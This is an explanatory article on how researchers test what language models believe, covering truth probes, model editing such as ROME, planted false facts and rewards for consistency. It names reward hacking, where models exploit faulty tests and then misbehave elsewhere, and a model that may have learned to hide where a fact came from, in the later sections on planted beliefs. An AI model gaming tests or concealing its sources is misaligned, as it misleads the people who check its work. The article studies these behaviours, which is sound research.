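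| p₁ ("Yes") | p₂ ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

CCS penalizes a probe that accepts both answers, so unlike a paraphrase set, it guards against a constant "Yes". But the loss also rewards extreme numbers. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* points out that a probe at 0.6 and 0.4 can always improve by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, whatever the model's actual confidence. The probe's output can therefore indicate at most which answer the model favors. The last two rows of the table give opposite answers but have the same loss, so researchers need information beyond CCS to decide which of its two groups is the true one.

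CCS was often over 80% accurate in the original experiments, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. This raised the hope that it could reveal a model's knowledge even when the model's output contradicted it. However, accuracy ranged from 84.8% for UnifiedQA to 62.1% for GPT-J, the only model tested with the same general architecture as today's chatbots.

### Why consistency doesn't single out truth

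*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), by Farquhar and colleagues, proves that the loss can't identify knowledge by itself. Take any rule that sorts questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for questions in the first group and 0 for the rest. Now imagine a probe that gives

p₁ = h and p₂ = 1 − h

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the first term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is also zero. This probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though it only counts letters. A probe that divided the questions in any other way, including at random, would also have the lowest possible loss.

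The proof allows any probe, while a real CCS probe is simple and can use only features that are easy to read from the model's activations. If truth were the only such feature, the probe would still find it, so the researchers also ran experiments. When they added one of two irrelevant words to the end of each question, the probe often learned to distinguish the words. When they added the opinion of a fictional character, Alice, it often tracked her opinion. Ordinary methods for finding patterns also did about as well as CCS on the same contrast pairs, which suggests that the consistency term contributed little to CCS's success.

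Normalization, which is meant to remove distracting features, removes only the difference between the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that the most prominent feature that remains needn't be knowledge. The paper proposes grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately, so that a feature such as an added word no longer stands out. This helps with features that divide the data into recognizable groups, but it can't separate truth from something that nearly always goes with it, such as what most people believe.

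### Failures under negation and rewording

*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (Levinstein and Herrmann) tested probes in LLaMA 30B on plain sentences and their negations. The first probes were trained on sentences labelled true or false. They did well on new subjects but badly on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Five of the six probes did worse than chance on these, although about half of those sentences were true. A probe that ignored "doesn't" would produce this pattern, because it would accept the negation of every sentence it accepted. Adding 550 negated sentences to the training data, along with the positive version of every test sentence, improved the results surprisingly little.

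They then trained CCS probes on pairs made from the same sentences. The probes achieved a low loss, so their outputs were nearly consistent across negation, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because a CCS probe's two groups can always be swapped. The probes had learned something other than truth that also reversed when a sentence was negated, which is Farquhar and colleagues' theoretical result in practice.

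A probe can fail on negated sentences even when the model represents truth. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two directions in models' activations, one that follows truth in both positive and negated sentences and another that reverses when a sentence is negated. A probe trained only on positive sentences can't distinguish the two, so it may learn a mixture that fails on negations. Training on a balance of positive and negated sentences, as in a balanced questionnaire, produced probes that worked much better.

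Rewording can make probes less reliable even when it doesn't involve negation. Patrick Haller and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes became worse at separating true statements from false ones as the statements looked less like the models' training data, even when the meaning stayed the same. Noël's probes for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested were similarly sensitive to how the prompt was framed. When a probe's output changes with the wording, the model's belief may have changed, or the probe may have been measuring something else. A researcher could distinguish these by checking whether the model's answers and actions change too.

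A probe that gives the same result for every rewording of a sentence would still need to pass Herrmann and Levinstein's test of use, which requires that changing the representation changes what the model does. Otherwise, the probe might be detecting how often people assert the sentence, which the model stores but doesn't use when it answers.

### Finding the most coherent set of labels

A newer method asks for consistency across a whole collection of statements instead of within single pairs. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for the set of labels that a pretrained model finds most coherent. The score for a set of labels is

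score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of the labels) − number of contradictions

where the model predicts each label from all the other labelled examples, and α sets how much those predictions count. The search starts with a few random labels, adds or changes labels one at a time, repairs contradictions and mostly keeps changes that raise the score.

The search needs both parts. If it labelled every statement "True", the model could predict each label easily, and the first part would be high. But "The Weisshorn is higher than the Matterhorn" and "The Matterhorn is higher than the Weisshorn" can't both be true, so the second part would count a contradiction. Many arbitrary sets of labels avoid contradictions, but they would be hard for the model to predict.

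The researchers used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 without human labels. On average, it performed about as well as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. This shows that ICM's labels were useful, but not that they were the model's beliefs. The method failed to recover an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing made that preference stand out to the pretrained model.

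*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for this dependence. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours and proves that maximizing it works when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data. Maximizing coherence requires no labels, but it relies on what the model has already learned, including its misconceptions.

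ICM could choose false labels over true ones if the false ones are easier to predict. Suppose it is labelling ten statements about which of two mountains is higher. If the model can predict each true label with probability 0.8, their log-probabilities add up to −2.2. If it can predict labels that always favour the more famous mountain with probability 0.9 each, the total is −1.1. Neither set contains a contradiction, so ICM would choose the labels based on fame. Those labels might match the model's answers in every wording, and even its beliefs. Their coherence can't show whether they do, because it would be just as high if the model had correct beliefs about the heights and the labels based on fame were just easier to predict.

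## Beliefs put into models on purpose, and models trained to agree with themselves

Nobody knows for certain what a model believes about an ordinary fact, so researchers have no known answers to check tests of belief against. Planted facts are the closest substitute. A researcher picks a false proposition that the model rejects, changes the model until it asserts that proposition, and then runs several tests. If the model passes one test but fails the others, the planted fact is shallow, and the test it passed didn't detect this.

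Suppose a researcher trains a model on the false claim that the Matterhorn is 4,578 metres high. The researcher knows what the claim was but still has to test what the model learned from it. Rewordings of "How high is the Matterhorn?" would show whether the model gives the false figure however the question is phrased. "Is the Weisshorn higher than the Matterhorn?" would show whether the model uses the figure, because the answer should change from "Yes" to "No".

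### Correcting one answer at a time

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, corrected wrong answers in small models with about 100 million parameters. They trained a second network to make the corrections. It receives a question, the model's wrong answer and the right one, and outputs a change to the model's weights. The researchers then checked rewordings of the corrected question and, on another dataset, facts that follow from the corrected one:

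| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase consistency, zsRE (questions about people and things) | 61% | 95% |
| Paraphrase consistency, Wikidata5m (facts about people) | 25% | 85% |
| Entailed facts answered correctly, LeapOfThought | 58% | 76% |

On Wikidata5m, consistency rose to 77% even for facts on which the model's answers had previously disagreed completely. One change to the weights can therefore produce most of the agreement that a paraphrase test measures.

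Accuracy on the entailed facts improved less. A model that learns that a viper is a vertebrate, for example, should also accept that a viper has a brain. These are true-or-false questions, so guessing would get about half of them right. The 58% isn't a proper baseline either, because the model rejected the original facts before the update and wouldn't be expected to accept what follows from them.

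The second network's loss can include a term that rewards the right answer to paraphrases. On Wikidata5m, this term raised success on paraphrases by 17 points, so part of the agreement there came from training for it. On zsRE, the term made no difference, and ordinary training on the single question did about as well. On Wikidata5m, correcting one fact about a person, such as an award, also changed the model's answer to an unrelated question about the same person, such as where they studied, 52% of the time.

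### How ROME rewrites a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model stores a fact. They scrambled the subject's name in the input, restored the model's internal states one at a time, and noted which ones brought back the right answer. Restoring states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had a large effect. They concluded that a component there works like a lookup table that takes in a vector representing the subject (the key) and outputs a vector representing facts about the subject (the value).

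Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one entry in this table. In an example from *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023), an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. ROME would do this in three steps:

1. Run the model on 50 short random texts followed by "Eiffel Tower", and average the component's activations at the last token. This gives the key, k.
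2. Search for a value, v, that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", without much change to how it completes "Eiffel Tower is a".
3. Change the component's weights, W, so that the key now produces the new value while other keys are disturbed as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and Λ is proportional to v − Wk, the gap between the new value and the old one.

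Meng and colleagues built a test collection called CounterFact, partly from ParaRel's templates, to see how well such edits work. The paraphrase score is the share of rewordings for which

P(new answer) > P(old answer)

After the Eiffel Tower edit, the prompt "The location of the Eiffel Tower is" passes if the model gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris". The neighbourhood score measures whether the model's answers about similar subjects stay the same, so the model should still place the Louvre in Paris.

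| | GPT-2 XL before | GPT-2 XL after ROME | GPT-J before | GPT-J after ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited sentence | 22.2% | 100.0% | 16.3% | 99.9% |
| Paraphrases | 24.7% | 96.4% | 18.6% | 99.1% |
| Neighbours | 78.1% | 75.4% | 83.0% | 78.9% |

A model could pass the paraphrase test by giving Rome a probability of 2% and Paris 1%. Such narrow passes seem uncommon, since the new answer led by an average of 63 percentage points on paraphrases for GPT-2 XL and 74 for GPT-J.

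The way ROME works suggests a more serious doubt, because the edit responds to the subject's name, which nearly all rewordings keep. One would expect a high score from an edit that ties an answer to a name. That score isn't guaranteed, since the model still has to produce "Rome" from the new value for each wording, and MEND, a competing method, scored only 65% and 54% on the same two models. Meng and colleagues also note that the edits work in one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so altering both takes two edits.

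### Asking edited models about consequences

Researchers call the changes that an edit ought to cause elsewhere ripple effects. If a model learns that Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as British prime minister, it should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, wrote thousands of such questions, each of which depends on a chain of two to four facts. They edited between one and four facts in each chain and asked the question in three wordings, counting the answer as correct if the model got any of them right. These are the results for GPT-J:

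| | Edited facts recalled | Questions about consequences | The same, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT (an extension of ROME to many facts) | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |

The figures before editing, which are for the original facts and their consequences, show that GPT-J already wasn't good at combining facts. Editing made it far worse. Forgotten facts can't explain much of the drop, because Zhong and colleagues used only chains whose original facts GPT-J could recall, and after ROME's edits it still recalled every fact in 85% of the chains. Better recall of the new facts also didn't mean better answers about their consequences. MEMIT planted 23 percentage points more of its facts than MEND, but the model did slightly worse after MEMIT's edits when it had to use the facts without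 written reasoning.

Written reasoning helped ROME most, probably because it turns a question about consequences into a series of direct ones. Once the model has written that Sunak is the prime minister, it only has to recall who is married to Sunak. Writing the same fact into several layers is another possible remedy, but *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that GPT-J's scores began to fall clearly when the edit covered six layers.

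The old fact may also survive the edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that models edited with ROME still encode the original facts, but attend so strongly to the edited subject that they don't output them. The researchers trained a sparse mask on a small set of edits, and it restored original facts that weren't in that set. Without such a mask, an edited model could answer every rewording with the new fact while still encoding the old one.

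*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) proposes a score for such half-successful edits, the self-refutation rate:

self-refutation rate = edits contradicted in at least one reply / edits asserted when asked directly

This rate excludes edits that failed altogether, so it measures shallowness rather than failure. But a single contradiction counts against an edit, so the rate depends on how many questions the researcher asks, as does the all-agree rate for paraphrases.

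### How deeply models believe planted facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a move to a new league, while others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. The researchers compared three methods:

- Prompting: a system prompt written to be as convincing as possible.
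- Editing: AlphaEdit, a more recent method that also rewrites associations in the weights.
- Synthetic documents: training on 40,000 articles, textbook pages and other texts that treat the false fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

They then measured how deep the belief went. To test generality, they gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered but wasn't mentioned. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the planted fact, or had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact for four turns. They also used truth probes to check whether the model represented the planted fact as true.

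| | Generality | Robustness | Standard truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mostly high | Low | Mostly high |
| Editing | Low | Low | Low |
| Synthetic documents | High, except for absurd facts | High, except for absurd facts | High, except for absurd facts |

The comparison puts editing at a disadvantage because AlphaEdit handles short associations. These facts came with several paragraphs of background, which the researchers had to cut into single sentences. The judge also skipped ambiguous replies, so a high rate means only that most of the clear replies favoured the planted fact.

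The prompted models used the false fact in their work, and the standard probe classified it as true, but the models often abandoned it when challenged. Of these three kinds of test, only the challenges, which tested robustness, showed that the belief was shallow.

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues came close to creating a known case of non-belief by telling a model to pretend that the false fact was true. The model scored well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, but poorly when they also told it to scrutinize its own reasoning. Direct questions therefore couldn't distinguish a model trained on the fact from one that was only pretending.

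In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of training texts at 40,000 but varied how diverse they were. At one extreme, every text was a paraphrase of the same description of the false fact. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on diverse documents, but much worse when they had to apply the fact. A paraphrase consistency test asks direct questions in different wordings, so it would probably have missed this difference too.

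The documents may have made the generality tests easier, since the description they were based on included some of the false fact's implications. A model could pass a question about one of these implications by remembering it. The models' estimates also changed for remote consequences, such as the effect of the false law of gravity on the chance of finding planets around other stars, and memory is less likely to explain those changes.

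Even synthetic documents sometimes produced a belief that depended on the situation. One model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The researchers also trained stricter probes to detect any difference between planted falsehoods and true statements. These detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of five about earlier events. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a statement, because the probes seem to have responded partly to how normal the statement sounded, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

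### Planted beliefs in 2026

Planting beliefs with synthetic documents normally takes a new training run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to believe whatever appeared in a special tag in its prompt. They counted a reply as belief only if it acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions about facts that weren't in the training set, the belief rate rose from 9% for the original Qwen3-8B to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. When a user pushed back twice, the belief held up less well than one planted with documents. In the second challenge, though, the user claimed to have checked authoritative references, which a reasonable believer might treat as evidence, so giving way doesn't necessarily show that the belief was shallow.

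The trained model still sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" supported its answer, so Sutradhar and Roger rewarded it for acting on the fact without naming the source. The belief rate rose further, but the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief. They acknowledge that the model might have learned to hide where the fact came from without believing it any more strongly.

They therefore also used a check that played no part in the reward. The Jacobian lens translates activations in a model's middle layers into the words they point towards. When the original model processed a false fact in the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often. In the trained models, they appeared about as rarely as for true facts. This is evidence that the trained models weren't internally rejecting the false fact. But such words would also be rare in a model that had learned to follow the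 tag without assessing its contents, so the result alone doesn't establish belief.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a planted belief affects what a model learns later. They planted the view that reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a fault in the task, for example by making a program quit before anyone can test it. After training on about 56,000 documents, Llama 3.3 70B expressed this view when asked directly, applied it in related tasks, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks.

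The researchers then trained the model on programming problems with faulty tests, which taught it to hack the tests. Models that learn this often start to misbehave in other ways, such as framing a colleague for a crime. Telling a model in its prompt that hacking is acceptable prevents most of this, so a model that really believed the same thing should have been protected too. Instead, it misbehaved more, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for models without the planted view.

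The same technique worked when it didn't have to override an existing association. The model didn't already link reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, and documents that made this link changed its ethical answers after it learned to hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that synthetic documents can create a new association but can't, at this scale, replace one that a model absorbed from far more text. The planted view might still have been a belief of some kind, held alongside an older association that controlled what the model learned. The study covers one model and one set of tasks, and it concerns an attitude to cheating rather than a fact. Still, the model passed every behavioural test of how deeply it held the planted view, and only later training revealed that its old association was intact.

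### Rewarding a model for agreement

Developers have a practical reason to train for consistency, since a bank's customers should get the same instructions however they ask about closing an account. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a way to do this for models that look up documents before answering. It works in five steps:

1. A larger model writes six paraphrases of a question.
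2. The model in training answers each paraphrase four times.
3. Each reply earns a reward equal to its average similarity to the replies to the other paraphrases. To save computation, the researchers compare it with a random sample of these.
4. The reward becomes an "advantage" by subtracting the average reward for that paraphrase and dividing by the standard deviation.
5. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

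Leaving out a limit on the size of each step, the loss is

loss = −average of (new probability / old probability × advantage) + β × drift

where the probabilities are those of the reply before and after the update, and drift measures how far the model has moved from its original behaviour. Similarity is the overlap in words between two replies. When correct answers are available, the reward can also include accuracy. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with a model judging whether replies to different wordings agreed:

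| Dataset | Reward | Agreement before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | Agreement and accuracy | 78% → 91% | 56% → 77% |
| ELI5 (long explanations) | Agreement only | 63% → 73% | 74% → 78% |
| Natural Questions (long answers) | Agreement only | 53% → 59% | 61% → 59% |

Agreement improved in every case, and rewarding it did little or no harm to accuracy. In a separate test on TriviaQA with a smaller Qwen model, rewarding only agreement led to 51.5% accuracy, rewarding only accuracy led to 54.0%, and rewarding both led to 60.0%.

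However, the reward does not depend on whether the answer is true. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to each wording of the Weisshorn question with probability p. A "Yes" matches a reply to another wording with probability p, and a "No" with probability 1 − p. If p is 0.6, the expected reward is 0.6 for a "Yes", 0.4 for a "No" and 0.52 on average. Training therefore makes "Yes" more likely, which increases its reward again. When p reaches 1, every reply gets the maximum reward, so training has no differences to learn from and the answer stays fixed. The same would happen if the initial lean came from a preference for the word "yes", and a lean towards "No" would become an equally firm "No". A model could also get the maximum reward on every question by always giving the same reply.

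The researchers added the drift penalty to prevent this sort of exploitation when they didn't reward accuracy, but it hardly restrains a model that already leans one way. With their setting of β = 0.05, moving from 60% to 100% "Yes" would add a penalty of about 0.03 and raise the average reward by 0.48. The penalty does more to prevent replies that the original model would almost never have given.

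Training models to agree with themselves probably improved accuracy in these experiments because the most common answer was usually right, which is also why voting improves accuracy. The models could also read documents that often contained the answer. On questions where the most common answer is wrong, the same training would make models give that wrong answer more consistently.

Measuring similarity by word overlap is also risky. On Natural Questions, a comparison model trained to imitate reference answers had more word overlap between its replies than the untrained model (37% compared with 14%), but the judge found that its replies agreed in content less often (36% compared with 53%).

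### Consistency where truth is hard to check

Nobody knows whether insects are conscious, so nobody can reward a model for answering that philosophical question correctly. Caspar Oesterheld argues in a blog post that models might be rewarded for consistency instead. People who disagree about insects can still agree that two versions of a question should get the same answer, and a model can write and check such versions automatically. The hope is that a model would have to think more carefully to stay consistent.

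Oesterheld tested this with models that rated critiques of arguments. He compared their ratings of each critique with their ratings of a light rewording, for 398 rewordings. A model that gave everything nearly the same rating would look very consistent, so he divided by how much its ratings varied overall:

inconsistency = average squared difference between rewordings / variance of all ratings

Suppose one model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.02 and typically change by 0.01 when the critique is reworded. A second model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25 and typically change by 0.05. The first model's ratings change less, but its inconsistency, the squared change divided by the variance, is 0.25, compared with 0.04 for the second. This measure follows the logic of reliability theory and can identify a model that barely distinguishes good critiques from bad ones. A model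 can still lower its inconsistency by exaggerating, since giving only very high and very low ratings increases the variance without requiring better judgement.

Across 32 models, the more inconsistent ones tended to rank the critiques less accurately, with a correlation of 0.38, or 0.19 if one extreme outlier is included. A more relevant test varied the instructions given to a single model, since a developer who trains for consistency is also changing one model. The correlation was 0.24 across 116 prompts and settings for GPT-5 Nano, and only 0.03 across 105 for Claude 3 Haiku. Random error in both measures would have weakened these correlations, so the true relationship may be stronger. But at the measured strength, a developer who selected for consistency would gain little competence and could easily end up with a model that is consistent but judges poorly.

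### Tests that keep their value

Training a model for consistency makes agreement weaker evidence of belief, even if it also improves the model. In the earlier example with the cue, eight matching answers were 2.2 times as likely from a model with the belief (66%) as from one without it (30%). If this training raises both figures to 99%, the ratio falls to 1, and matching answers are no longer evidence for or against the belief.

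Other tests keep their value as long as the training doesn't cover them:

| Test | Training that would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Rewordings | Rewards for agreement, or paraphrases in the training data |
| Complements | Rewards for giving opposite answers to opposite questions |
| Consequences | Documents that spell out those consequences |
| Scrutiny and challenge | Rewards for defending an answer or hiding its source |
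| Internal readouts | Rewards that depend on the readout |
| Effect on later learning | Training that simulates the later learning |

Training a model on one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve another. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts until paraphrases almost always agreed, its forecasts for statements and their negations contradicted each other as often as before. Asking the negated question would therefore still expose a model that had learned to say "Yes" to every wording of a question about the Weisshorn.

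A test can also become weaker evidence when developers use it to choose between versions of a method, even if it isn't part of the training loss. Hase and colleagues chose between versions of their method partly by how well the updates carried over to paraphrases and entailed facts, and Slocum and colleagues reported the best-performing variant of each technique. This selection favors any version that passes the test, including those that pass in shallow ways. It weakens the test less than training on it directly would, but the effect grows with the number of versions a developer tries.

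Developers can preserve some of their evidence by deciding in advance which tests to leave out of both training and selection. Someone who used Oesterheld's reward for questions about insects could train only on rewordings and save a rule of probability for testing. Under that rule, the model should never give "insects and crabs are conscious" a higher probability than "insects are conscious". A model that had learned a separate fixed answer to each question wouldn't reliably follow it.
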